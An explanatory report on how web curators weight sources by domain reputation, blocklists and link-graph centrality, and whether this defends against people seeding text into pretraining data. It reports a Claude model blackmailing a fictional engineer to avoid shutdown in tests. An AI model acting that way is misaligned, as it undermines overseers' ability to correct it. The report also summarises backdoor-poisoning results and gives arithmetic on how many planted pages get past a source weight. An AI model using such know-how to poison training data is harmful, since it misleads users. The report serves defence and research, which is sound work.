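# Domain reputation and link-graph signals for weighting web sources in pretraining corpora

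## How the source of a page affects whether a model is trained on it

Source reputation is any score or label that a curator of pretraining data attaches to the place where a page appears rather than to the page's text. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it from the public web. Curators can use reputation to admit a site, exclude it, or sample its pages more or less often. They can derive it from lists of addresses, hyperlinks between sites, citations in Wikipedia, votes on social media or popularity rankings. These signals might pick out text that trains better models, and they might make it harder for an outsider to plant text in the training data. Both benefits depend on where a page's source affects how the page is used, and in the pipelines that developers have published,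 it has less effect than one might expect.

### One page on its way into a corpus

Suppose Anna has written about tides at https://anna.example.com/tides. The host is the full hostname, anna.example.com. The registered domain is example.com, the part its owner pays to register. If the owner gives a free blog to anyone who signs up, example.com is also a platform, a site where many people the owner doesn't know publish. A curator who scores registered domains gives Anna the reputation of the whole platform, including its spammers. A curator who scores hosts can judge her separately, but a spammer can then escape a bad score by moving to a new host. Some platforms put their users in the path instead (example.com/anna), so scoring by host can't distinguish between them.

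The source of Anna's article can affect how the article is used in training in five ways: how deeply the crawler visits the site, whether the source is excluded outright, which examples train a quality classifier, how much weight the source gets, and what address the model sees, if the developer shows it the address during training.

The source of a page first matters when the web is crawled. Many open corpora start from Common Crawl, a foundation that fetches web pages in bulk and publishes them openly. Its crawler can fetch only a limited number of pages. Ostendorff (2026) explains in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* that the crawler divides this number among sites mainly by harmonic centrality, a score for how close a site lies to all others in the network of links. If few sites link to Anna's, the crawler may fetch her front page but not her pages about tides. Every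 corpus built on Common Crawl inherits that choice, whether or not its curators care about reputation.

Software then extracts the readable text from the page's code. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) gained at least 2.5 points on their core set of tests by extracting the text themselves instead of using the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies. Their project, DCLM, is a public testbed for comparing ways of curating 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text.

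An address filter can drop Anna's article before any software examines its text, either because example.com is on a blocklist or, in a stricter design, because it is missing from an allowlist. Later steps mostly ignore the source. Rules discard pages by length, language, or the frequency of symbols and common words. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, so a hundred reposts of the article count for little more than one. Ostendorff surveyed the filters behind the large open corpora and reports that they work on text alone, with only two exceptions: blocklists of domains by category, and starting lists of links gathered from social media.

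The quality classifier is the strictest filter. Li and colleagues trained a small text classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half a random sample of web text that had already passed the rules. They scored everything that remained and kept the top 10%. The classifier doesn't take a page's address as input, but source still affects the scores through the choice of good examples. These were a collection of instructions with answers and high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where users explain things in simple language. Models trained on the pages selected this way scored 3.5 points higher on the core tests than models trained on the best selection made with more conventional examples, such as Wikipedia and books. The votes of one Reddit community therefore help determine which pages are kept from across the web, and an article written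 in that forum's style has an advantage whatever site it is on.

The last step is sampling, in which a developer can draw a source's pages more or less often by a factor called the source weight. The open recipe that Li and colleagues took from the LLaMA and RedPajama projects draws 67% of its text from Common Crawl and 33% from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv and GitHub. Adding those curated sources to three less heavily filtered web corpora raised core scores by 1.4 to 2.2 points, but adding them to Li and colleagues' own filtered corpus lowered the score by 1.2 points. These weights separate Wikipedia from the web at large but are too coarse to distinguish one ordinary web host from another. Li and colleagues don't describe showing the model each page's address so that it can learn which sources are reliable.

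Apart from blocklists, then, a documented open pipeline would treat Anna's article almost the same between the crawl and the final mixture, whatever its address.

### Seeding

That matters if Anna isn't writing about tides for people interested in them. Seeding means publishing web text to influence what future models learn from it, and a person who does this is a seeder. A seeder might want models to repeat a false account of an event, recommend a brand of kettle, or expect AI systems to behave in a particular way. A seeder may mean well, and could publish stories about trustworthy machines in the hope that later models will behave like them.

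Someone can also plant text in training data without owning a site. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could potentially alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open corpus. Weighting sources by domain reputation would give the planted text the same weight as the rest of Wikipedia.

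### The portrayal of AI

Researchers have examined one of these aims, the portrayal of AI, in unusual detail because they worry that existing web pages already influence models this way without anyone intending it. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) that a powerful model trained to predict blog posts about powerful models with bad goals becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. The hypothesis that text depicting AI as hostile makes models behave that way is called self-fulfilling misalignment. Supposedly, this happens because pretraining teaches a model how an "AI assistant" tends to behave in text, and developers later ask the model to be one. Turner still called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

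Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, which meant dropping 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents (news stories, papers, science fiction), in which AIs chose badly for one version and well for the other. Each test question put the model in a scenario, such as designing its own successor, and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The researchers held out 1,503 of the 4,174 questions, writing no matching documents for them.

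| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Of the last two rows, only the bottom one is striking. Choosing randomly between two actions would score 50%, so the model started near chance and stayed there after stories about bad AIs were added. Its score on held-out questions did not change at all. After post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be a helpful and safe assistant, the model trained on those stories even behaved better than the ordinary one. The effect of the good examples also lasted. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared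 with 34% for the ordinary model.

However, when Tice and colleagues inserted documents only near the end of pretraining, the bad examples left an increase that outlasted post-training. A seeder cannot choose when a page appears in training, but developers tend to save what they consider their best text for the end, as Li and colleagues did when they tightened their classifier's threshold for the final phase. A page that scores well may therefore be more likely both to be included and to appear late in training.

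Tests on larger models have given the hypothesis less support. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI took 230,000 documents from each of Tice's two sets and trained models the size of o4-mini on one set or the other, followed by reasoning training but no safety training. Their paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, reports the expected ordering on Tice's own questions, with smaller gaps. On most chat tests, models trained on either set did about equally well. In agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly from those of a model that had seen neither set.

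Anthropic takes the hypothesis more seriously because of how its own models behaved. In test scenarios, Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, and Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Euronews (2026) quoted the company as saying the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* supports a narrower claim. A scaled-down run of post-training barely lowered the rate of misbehaviour, which suggests that the behaviour came from the pretrained model but doesn't show which kind of text caused it. A more telling result is that training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

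Whether such effects last depends heavily on what the developer does afterwards. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning, but the models ended up with different values because they had first trained on different documents about proper conduct. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) showed that changing a small share of the later training examples can undo this effect. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, then on 8,192 examples in which obeying the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When tested on cases where the charter and profit favoured different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour profit, it did so only 13% of the time.

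In conversation, though, the same model still recited and endorsed the charter. Developers control the last stage of training and can override a great deal of text with very little, which is discouraging for a seeder who wants to change how models act. This matters less to a seeder who wants to sell a kettle, because the model only has to repeat what the seeded text says about it.

### Why 250 documents can be enough, and for what

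Souly and colleagues studied a different kind of planted text, which teaches a model to respond to a trigger, a phrase that sets off unwanted behaviour in a model that otherwise acts normally. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the data. Planting 250 documents made models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, but planting 100 did not. The 250 documents worked at every size even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

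Souly and colleagues did not test whether the trigger still works after realistic post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger switched the model's output from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

The finding that 250 pages can teach a model to respond to a trigger doesn't show that 250 pages can change what it says on an ordinary topic. A trigger is a rare phrase, so hardly any other text in the corpus teaches the model to continue it differently, and this stays true as the corpus grows. But thousands of genuine pages may bear on a question such as which kettle is safest, and a larger corpus contains more of them. The seeder also needs to change the answer for everyone who asks in ordinary words. In that case, the planted share of the relevant text probably matters as well as the number of planted pages.

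The experiments on AI's portrayal are consistent with that expectation. Tice and colleagues wrote an average of 2,780 documents about misbehaving AIs for each of 2,671 questions, roughly 7.4 million in all, and moved the score by six points. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to treat exploiting flaws in its training tasks as compatible with good conduct. The attempt took about 56,000 documents and did not protect the model against the wider misbehaviour that such exploits can lead to. But neither experiment establishes a minimum, and Tice and colleagues list it as an open question whether a fixed quantity of text would be enough. A brand or person that almost nobody has written about probably behaves more like a trigger, because there are few competing pages.

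### Exclusion and dilution

Suppose a seeder gets 20,000 distinct pages past the text filters, and the curator distrusts their hosts enough to give them a source weight of 0.1. Each page then has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a pass through the data, so about 2,000 appear, eight times the 250 that sufficed for Souly's trigger. To reduce the expected count to 250, the curator would need a weight of 250 / 20,000 = 0.0125, and to reduce it to the 100 that failed, a weight of 0.005. A seeder who knows the weight is 0.1 can expect to get 250 pages through by getting 2,500 past the text filters.

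The calculation is different for a planted belief. If there are *n* planted pages at weight *w* and *m* honest pages on the same subject at full weight, the planted share is *wn* / (*wn* + *m*). With 20,000 planted pages and 80,000 honest ones, a weight of 0.1 cuts the planted share from 20% to 2.4%, which looks like a real defence. With only 500 honest pages, the same weight cuts it from about 98% to 80%, so the model still learns mostly from the planted pages.

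Source reputation therefore has to be judged as a defence on both exclusion and dilution. Exclusion is measured by whether it keeps planted pages out altogether, and how many honest pages it removes with them. Dilution is measured by whether the remaining planted pages are too few for the seeder's purpose, which depends on their number if the seeder is planting a trigger and on their share if the seeder is planting a belief. Even a very good blocklist that catches 95% of the 20,000 pages would leave 1,000 of them in the corpus. Excluding a site does have one advantage over giving it a low weight, because a seeder can make up for a low weight by publishing more pages on the same site but has to find another source if the site is excluded.

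## Allowlists and blocklists of web addresses

An address filter is the simplest use of source reputation. It only compares a page's address with a list, so it is fast and easy to explain. But someone has to add each site to the list, and new sites appear faster than anyone can judge them.

### How a filter reads an address

Suppose a blocklist contains example.com, a blogging platform, and the filter reaches an article at anna.example.com/tides. If the filter blocks only exact matches to the full host, it lets the article through, because anna.example.com isn't on the list. If it blocks any host that ends in example.com, it drops the article along with every other blog on the platform.

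Programs differ in whether a list entry for a domain also covers its subdomains. In Chromium's *URL Blocklist filter format*, a guide to blocking sites in a web browser, example.com covers the domain and all its subdomains, while .example.com, with a leading dot, covers only example.com itself. A curator who reuses one program's list in another could accidentally block a whole platform or miss most of it.

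Rules can also be narrower than a host. Apache's web crawler, Nutch, has a filter that can exclude a single path, so a curator could drop example.com/anna and keep the rest of the site. The filter checks rules for full hosts before rules for domains, and it accepts the address if no rule matches.

Some filters also look for words in the address, which lets them catch sites that nobody has listed. They may also block harmless sites, because a word or part of a word can mean something different in another address.

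Pipelines usually check addresses first because doing so takes little compute. One pipeline on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, does this to avoid extracting text from pages that the list rejects. If the list wrongly rejects a site, however, later checks can't recover its pages.

### The filters behind RefinedWeb and FineWeb

Several large open corpora use address filters derived from those of RefinedWeb, a corpus of five trillion tokens built for the Falcon language models. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains combined with a check for suspicious words. The domains come from UT1, a collection of blocklists that the Université Toulouse Capitole maintains and sorts by category. Schools commonly use UT1 to control which websites pupils can open. According to *Towards a Cleaner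 Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), people and automated programs contribute entries, and the maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates the lists two or three times a week.

RefinedWeb's filter uses ten UT1 categories, and "adult" supplies about 99% of the entries. The others include phishing, gambling and file hosting. RefinedWeb did not use UT1's category for false news. The table compares RefinedWeb's counts with those in Ecosyste.ms' *UT1 Blacklists*, a catalogue page for a copy of the lists from October 2024.

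| UT1 category | Entries in RefinedWeb's filter, 2023 | Entries in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4,516,478 | 4,642,992 |
| Phishing | 42,445 | 135,598 |
| Gambling | 1,365 | 5,661 |
| Hate and aggression | 390 | 394 |
| False news | not used | 1,085 |

Penedo and colleagues filtered by address rather than text because classifiers trained to spot toxic language can remove too much writing by minorities, and lists of banned words can remove medical and legal pages. They checked for words only in addresses, using three levels of severity. One occurrence of any of the most explicit terms was enough to reject an address, even inside a longer string, since fraudulent sites may break up words to avoid detection. Terms in the second group counted only as whole words. Milder words, such as "webcam", led to rejection only if an address contained at least two of them. The team left out fragments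 that also occur in innocent names such as "massachusetts".

The blocklist contained mistakes. When the team tested it on 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million (0.73%). Fewer than 100 domains were listed wrongly, but they accounted for a significant part of the matches because they included blogging platforms and pop-culture sites with thousands of pages each. Penedo and colleagues inspected every address with more than 4,000 matches and took the harmless ones off the list, so the corrected list would have removed less than 0.73% of the pages. Small sites listed by mistake probably stayed on it, because nobody checked addresses below that threshold.

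RefinedWeb's filter also blocks Wikipedia, arXiv, GitHub and Reddit. Developers often add those sources separately, so the team blocked them to avoid duplicates and to test how well models perform when trained on ordinary web pages alone, not because it distrusted them. A domain's absence from a corpus is therefore weak evidence about its reputation.

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) reused part of this setup to build FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They applied a blocklist for adult content, kept pages that a classifier identified as English, and removed repetitive or malformed text. Models trained on the result scored higher than models trained on unfiltered pages. However, they tested all these filters together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the blocklist's effect. A list that affects so few pages probably has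 little effect on average test scores.

### Newer corpora

The open corpora of 2025 and 2026 mostly keep the same design. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to other languages, starts from pages that passed the same kind of adult-content blocklist. *K2-V2* (2025) lists address filtering as one stage in processing 99 Common Crawl snapshots.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an address filter that reused the banned words from RefinedWeb and FineWeb. It removed 2.3 billion of 252.6 billion documents, or 0.9%. All the filters together removed 84.9% of the pool, so the address filter accounted for only about 1% of removals. It also took less than 2% of the processing time.

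Text that passes an address check can still need much more filtering. In *FLUX*, a company paper, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on text that had passed only address and language filters and deduplication, and it scored 41.76 on their combined tests. Adding standard rules about the text itself removed 45% of the remaining tokens and raised the score to 44.24.

Some curators exclude sites for legal reasons. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) used UT1 on part of its data, but it also dropped any site that had no robots.txt file, where owners state which crawlers may fetch their pages, or whose file disallowed Common Crawl's crawler in July 2024. This respects publishers who have opted out, but it may favor less reliable sites, because a newspaper that sells subscriptions has a reason to block crawlers that a seeder does not.

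### Allowlists and the unknown site

An allowlist, unlike a blocklist, excludes a page unless its source is on the list. The Chinese Corpora Internet (CCI) is an example. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the first version in November 2023, with 104 gigabytes of text from mainland Chinese websites it considered trustworthy. The academy wanted a safer alternative to existing Chinese corpora, which mixed useful text with material it regarded as risky.

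Text filters were still useful after the sites had been approved. In 2024 the academy ran a quality classifier over the third version of CCI, kept roughly half the text, and reported that models trained on this half did better. Standards for approval also differ. A foreign reader may not trust a site on politics even if a Chinese institution considers it safe.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) also resembles an allowlist, but its curators chose sources by licence, collecting public-domain and openly licensed text. They then set different filters for each source. The filters kept 6.9 million of 51 million openly licensed pages from Common Crawl (13%), 85% of documents from the Directory of Open Access Books, and 1,406 of 1,412 documents from the Public Domain Review, an online journal. Because the thresholds differed, these figures aren't a strict comparison of quality. They do illustrate a practical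 problem with choosing sources carefully, since the cleanest may be very small.

Blocklists and allowlists differ most in how they treat a site nobody has assessed. Suppose Anna moves her tide articles to a domain she registered yesterday, and a seeder registers another domain the same afternoon. A blocklist admits both sites and an allowlist rejects both, because neither site is on either list.

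Someone trying to plant text in a pretraining corpus can sometimes get past a blocklist just by registering a new domain, which typically costs $10 to $15 a year. To get past an allowlist, they need approval for their own site or a way to publish on one that is already approved. But an allowlist also excludes legitimate sites that haven't been approved, including those of specialists whose pages may be the only good ones on their subject.

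### How much of the web has a rating

A curator could try to reduce the number of unknown sites with professional ratings. Journalists at the company NewsGuard score news sites out of 100 using nine criteria, including whether a site repeatedly publishes false claims and whether it discloses its owner. Media Bias/Fact Check, a smaller independent project, grades outlets on political leaning and factual accuracy.

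Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert domain ratings in 2023 and found that they generally correlated highly, which suggests that the ratings don't depend mainly on who did the rating. They combined the six sets into a single score for 11,520 domains by estimating the missing ratings and then extracting the first principal component, the single scale that captures the most variation across the sets. Raters who agree closely about thousands of sites can still disagree about the one a curator needs to decide on, and they can also share a mistake, especially if they use similar criteria.

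Coverage is a much bigger problem than disagreement. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same 11,520 scores alongside monthly maps of the web made from Common Crawl. The November 2024 map contained 50.7 million domains, so about one domain in 4,400 had a score. An allowlist of well-rated domains would reject all the unscored domains, which make up more than 99.9% of that map, and a blocklist of badly rated domains would admit them.

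Counting domains somewhat overstates the gap, because a large newspaper publishes far more pages than a typical small site. Still, the domains that matter for seeding are often small or new. Kondrup and colleagues also assembled 662,575 labels that only mark a domain as reliable or not. Nearly all of these come from phishing collections, and just 4,818 come from misinformation collections. The team uses the known ratings to train models that estimate the credibility of unrated sites.

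### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, much of it from Russian state media and Telegram channels. VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) cites investigators' later findings that the network comprised more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, almost 10,000 a day. Links to it have also turned up in Wikipedia.

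The sites seem to have been made more for machines than for human readers, so investigators at the American Sunlight Project, a disinformation research group, suggested that their purpose was "LLM grooming", or filling training data with the Kremlin's version of events. The volume of articles alone can't confirm this inference about motive. If they are right, the operators are what this report calls seeders, on a very large scale.

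#### Do its pages reach training corpora?

RefinedWeb's excluded categories would not catch the network, since they cover pornography, fraud and similar material rather than propaganda. FineWeb's filters appear equally permissive. The best evidence is *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which searched FineWeb and FineWeb2 for the domains of known state media and extracted 118 million articles, all of which had passed the filters. The total is incomplete because it omits countries with 10,000 pages or fewer and languages with 100,000 or fewer.

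Finding state broadcasters in a corpus doesn't show how much of the Pravda network is there too, because the broadcasters are long-established and many sites link to them. A crawler that favours well-connected sites may fetch only a small part of each Pravda site. Deduplication should then remove many of the reposts, although a translated article doesn't look like a copy of the original. An open corpus probably contains some of the network's pages, but the 3.6 million articles the network published can't be taken as the number any model was trained on.

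Bergmanis and colleagues used blocklists to filter the existing web corpora, including FineWeb2, on which they trained TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. The blocklists covered outlets banned under EU law, sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator, and the Pravda network. The researchers also removed sources with more than four subdomains, which tended to contain spam. As far as they knew, nobody had filtered state propaganda from a language model's training data in this way before.

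After applying the blocklists, Bergmanis and colleagues still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and dropped the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the documents. Such a filter can remove propaganda from sites that nobody has listed, but it also discards honest writing about the same subjects, including independent Russian reporting on the war, and could leave the model with little Russian text about them. The published tests measure language quality, general knowledge and memorisation, so they don't show whether the filtering made the model less likely to repeat the network's claims.

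#### Do chatbots repeat its claims?

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Its analysts asked the chatbots about 15 claims the network was known to promote, phrasing each as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it.

Later that year, in the *Harvard Misinformation Review*, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed the conclusion. They tested four chatbots and found that about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and about 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the source was disputed. References to the network tended to appear where reliable outlets had published little on the subject, a gap researchers call a data void. On this account, the chatbots were using the only material they could find, rather than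 responding to a successful campaign to manipulate them.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. NewsGuard deliberately looked for weak points, and two of its three kinds of question pushed the chatbot towards the false claim. Its figure helps show what happens when someone asks about the network's chosen stories, but it is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users encounter those stories. Alyukov and colleagues' lower figures suggest that the general danger is smaller.

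Their explanation doesn't make the network harmless, however. A seeder would expect to succeed in a data void, where there are few reliable pages to dilute the planted ones. But the explanation does change the remedy. If the problem is a lack of reliable pages, publishing some could help every chatbot at once, while a blocklist would leave a chatbot with no sources on the claim.

#### Live search is a separate route

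Neither audit can show that the network influenced what a model learned in pretraining. Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer, so they can quote articles published after training ended. When a chatbot links to a Pravda page, its search tool most likely found the page.

*SWARM* (2026) searched for 20 recurring Russian propaganda narratives in nine languages, wording each query once neutrally and once in the propaganda's own terms. Of the 2,183 results in the released dataset, 15% came from domains on a blocklist of Russian propaganda. A typical search would presumably return fewer, since some of these queries used the propaganda's wording. But a search engine can deliver these pages to a chatbot even if the chatbot's developer removed them all from the training data.

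To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to switch off search and compare two models that differed only in whether their corpus included the network's pages. Researchers can't do this with commercial chatbots. Until someone does it with an open model, the audits are mainly evidence about chatbots as products and provide little evidence about whether a pretraining blocklist would have helped.

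### New sites and old lists

The Pravda network is easy to blocklist because it became famous, but most new sites attract no government investigation. NewsGuard also counts news sites that consist largely of AI-generated text and have little or no human oversight. It had found 49 by May 2023 and 2,089 by October 2025, an average of about 70 more each month. The count includes only sites its analysts noticed. Many of these sites probably exist to earn advertising money rather than to influence models, but both kinds are equally hard to blocklist.

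UT1 is updated two or three times a week, but it still misses sites that nobody has reported. Between RefinedWeb's count and October 2024, its phishing category more than tripled, while its category for hate and aggression gained four entries. A page that imitates a bank to steal passwords is relatively easy to identify as phishing, but deciding that a news site is deceptive can take a person days of reading. In October 2024, UT1's false-news category had 1,085 entries across all subjects and languages.

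Curators have an advantage over search engines because they can wait before filtering. A corpus built this year from crawls of the past decade can use this year's blocklist, so a site that went unnoticed in 2024 can still have all its pages removed in 2026. Bergmanis and colleagues benefited from this when they applied new lists to corpora that other teams had already filtered. Later lists don't help a developer who downloads an old corpus and relies on its original filters, and they can't correct a model that has already been trained. Old entries can also cause problems because a listed domain may have changed owners.

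A site that stays off blocklists can also benefit from how curators remove duplicates. FineWeb removed duplicates only within each snapshot, because removing them across all 96 snapshots had given worse results. An article that stays online can therefore enter the corpus again with each new crawl. If a blocklist includes the site before training, the seeder loses every copy. A replacement domain would get past the list, but it would start without the old site's incoming links, so Common Crawl's crawler would be less likely to visit it.

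## How centrality scores are computed from a crawl's link graph

Common Crawl publishes both its link graph and the site rankings that guide its crawls, so a curator or seeder can look up a site for free.

### From pages to a graph

A crawl's link graph is the network of hosts or registered domains connected by the hyperlinks a crawler found. Common Crawl has produced these graphs since 2017 and now releases one every month, built from three consecutive monthly crawls.

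Common Crawl's software extracts the links from each page, adds redirects, and reduces every address to its host (Common Crawl, 2017). All links from one host to another become a single connection, so if an article on anna.example.com links to two pages on tables.example.org, the two links count as one connection. The software then numbers the hosts, stores each connection as a pair of numbers, and computes the ranks. The tools are public in Common Crawl's *cc-webgraph* (2017), so anyone with enough memory can build and rank a graph the same way.

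Common Crawl also builds a graph of registered domains by merging hosts according to the public suffix list. This list contains the endings under which people can register names, such as .com and .co.uk. It also has a private section for companies that give out names under their own domains. In the notes to an earlier release, Common Crawl said that it ignored this section, so it treated all blogs on blogspot.com as one domain. Under that rule, Anna's blog has its own rank only in the host graph, and the domain graph omits links between blogs on her platform.

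Both graphs include links that no reader would click, such as those that load images, scripts and fonts. A company that supplies fonts to a million websites can therefore rank highly without publishing any text worth training on.

Common Crawl reports that its graph for June to August 2026 has 235.0 million hosts with 3.1 billion links between them, and 119.7 million registered domains with 2.5 billion links. Most of these hosts are only names the crawler found on other sites. In the release a month earlier, 74% of hosts had no outgoing links, because the crawler hadn't fetched them, had received only error pages, or had found no links to other hosts. Only 15% were in the largest group of hosts that can all reach one another by following links (Common Crawl, *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026*, 2026).

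The graph also depends heavily on how Common Crawl makes it. The release for November 2025 to January 2026 had 13.4 billion links between 279.4 million hosts. By the June to August release, links had fallen by 77% and hosts by only 16%, although each monthly crawl still contained about two billion pages. The web surely didn't lose three-quarters of its links in seven months, so something in the crawling or link extraction must have changed. A site's raw score can therefore fall between two releases even if nobody removed a link to it.

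### PageRank and harmonic centrality

Common Crawl publishes two scores for each site. An example web of five sites illustrates how they differ. A newspaper links to a university and a forum. The university links to the newspaper and to Anna's site. The forum and Anna's site each link only to the newspaper. A seeder's site links to the other four, and none of them links back.

PageRank is a score in which each site passes on part of its own score through its outgoing links:

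PR(x) = (1 − a)/n + a × Σ PR(y)/L(y)

The sum covers every site y that links to x. L(y) is the number of sites y links to, n is the number of sites in the graph, and a, the damping factor, is usually 0.85. The formula describes a reader who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random site. PR(x) is the share of time this reader spends on x. Common Crawl gives a simpler version without the damping factor. Without the random jumps, however, a reader who entered a group of sites that linked only to one another would never leave, and that group would end up with all the score.

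Nobody links to the seeder's site, so it gets only the first part, 0.15/5 = 0.03. The university receives half the newspaper's score and a quarter of the seeder's, so its score is 0.03 + 0.85 × (0.416/2 + 0.03/4) = 0.213. The newspaper's score also depends on the university's, so a program starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing noticeably.

Harmonic centrality depends on distance. If d(y, x) is the smallest number of links one must follow to get from y to x, then

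H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

where the sum covers every site y other than x. The university and the seeder's site are one step from Anna's site, the newspaper is two steps away, and the forum is three, so her score is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 2.83. If there is no path from y to x, y adds nothing. This is an advantage over closeness, an older measure that divides one by the total of the distances, because a single site with no path to x makes that total infinite. In a graph where most hosts have no outgoing links, that would happen to almost every site.

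| Site | PageRank | Harmonic centrality | The same sum over outgoing paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 0.416 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| University | 0.213 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| Forum | 0.213 | 3.00 | 1.83 |
| Anna's site | 0.127 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| Seeder's site | 0.030 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

The first two scores rank the sites in the same order, but the gaps between them are very different. Anna's site has 71% of the newspaper's harmonic centrality but only 31% of its PageRank. PageRank divides a site's score among all its links, so a link from a site with thousands of them adds little. In harmonic centrality, a site that links directly is one step away and contributes the same amount however many other sites it links to.

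A single link from one site to another guarantees the linked site at least half of the linking site's harmonic centrality. Every path to the linking site also reaches the linked site in one more step, and 1/(k + 1) is never less than half of 1/k. If the newspaper linked to the seeder's site once, the seeder's score would rise from 0 to 2.5. Common Crawl nevertheless considers harmonic centrality harder to manipulate than PageRank, and orders its published rankings by it.

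### Estimating distances with HyperBall

An exact calculation for the real graph would require a separate search from each of 235 million hosts through 3.1 billion links. Common Crawl instead uses HyperBall, a program in the University of Milan's WebGraph software. HyperBall estimates how many hosts lie within one step, two steps and so on of each host, without recording which hosts they are.

Each site starts with a counter that contains only itself. In every round, each site merges its counter with those of the sites that link to it. After one round, Anna's counter covers her own site, the university and the seeder's site. The second round adds the newspaper, and the third adds the forum. Starting before the first round, the totals are 1, 3, 4 and 5, so two sites are one step away, one is two steps away, and one is three steps away. Anna's centrality score is therefore 2/1 + 1/2 + 1/3 =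 2.83, as before.

A counter must not count a site twice if it arrives by two routes, but storing a list of names for every site would take far too much memory. HyperBall instead converts each name into a random-looking string of zeros and ones and records only the length of the longest run of zeros at the start of any string. About one string in a thousand starts with ten zeros, so a record of ten suggests that the counter has processed roughly a thousand different sites. The same name always produces the same string, so a repeat can't change the record. To merge two counters, the program keeps the higher record. A single record gives only a very rough estimate, so each counter splits the names among many records and combines them. More records make the estimate more accurate but use more memory.

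According to WebGraph's *Class HyperBall*, it is only safe to stop iterating when no counter changes, though on a well-behaved graph one can stop once the totals have almost stopped growing. In *Page Rank in 2025*, the Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel replied to Bertasi (2025) that a laptop with 32 GiB of memory can process a domain graph of about 100 million nodes. Host graphs can be much harder to process. One from late 2017 grew to 5.1 billion hosts, and Common Crawl released it without PageRank.

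The scores are estimates, and many sites in the middle of the ranking have nearly equal scores, so a difference of a few thousand places there probably means very little.

### Which links count

The last column of the table shows why link direction matters. If harmonic centrality counted outgoing paths, the seeder's site would rank first even though no other site links to it. A seeder could then make a site one of the most central on the web just by copying a large web directory onto one page.

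Common Crawl's public descriptions fit that version. The formula on its statistics page uses d(v, u), which in the usual notation is the distance from the site being scored to another site. In *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking*, a post on Common Crawl's blog, Burns (2026) writes that a domain with a strong score "can reach many other domains through fewer link hops". But Paolo Boldi and Sebastiano Vigna, whose paper Common Crawl cites for the measure, sum 1/d(y, x), which uses distances to the site being scored.

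The use of HyperBall doesn't establish whether centrality scores are based on incoming or outgoing links. HyperBall follows the outgoing links of the graph it is given, so WebGraph's developers recommend reversing every link to compute the usual version, which is based on incoming links. Common Crawl publishes a reversed copy of its graph with each release, but this is weak evidence that its scores use incoming links, because HyperBall can also use a reversed copy to run faster.

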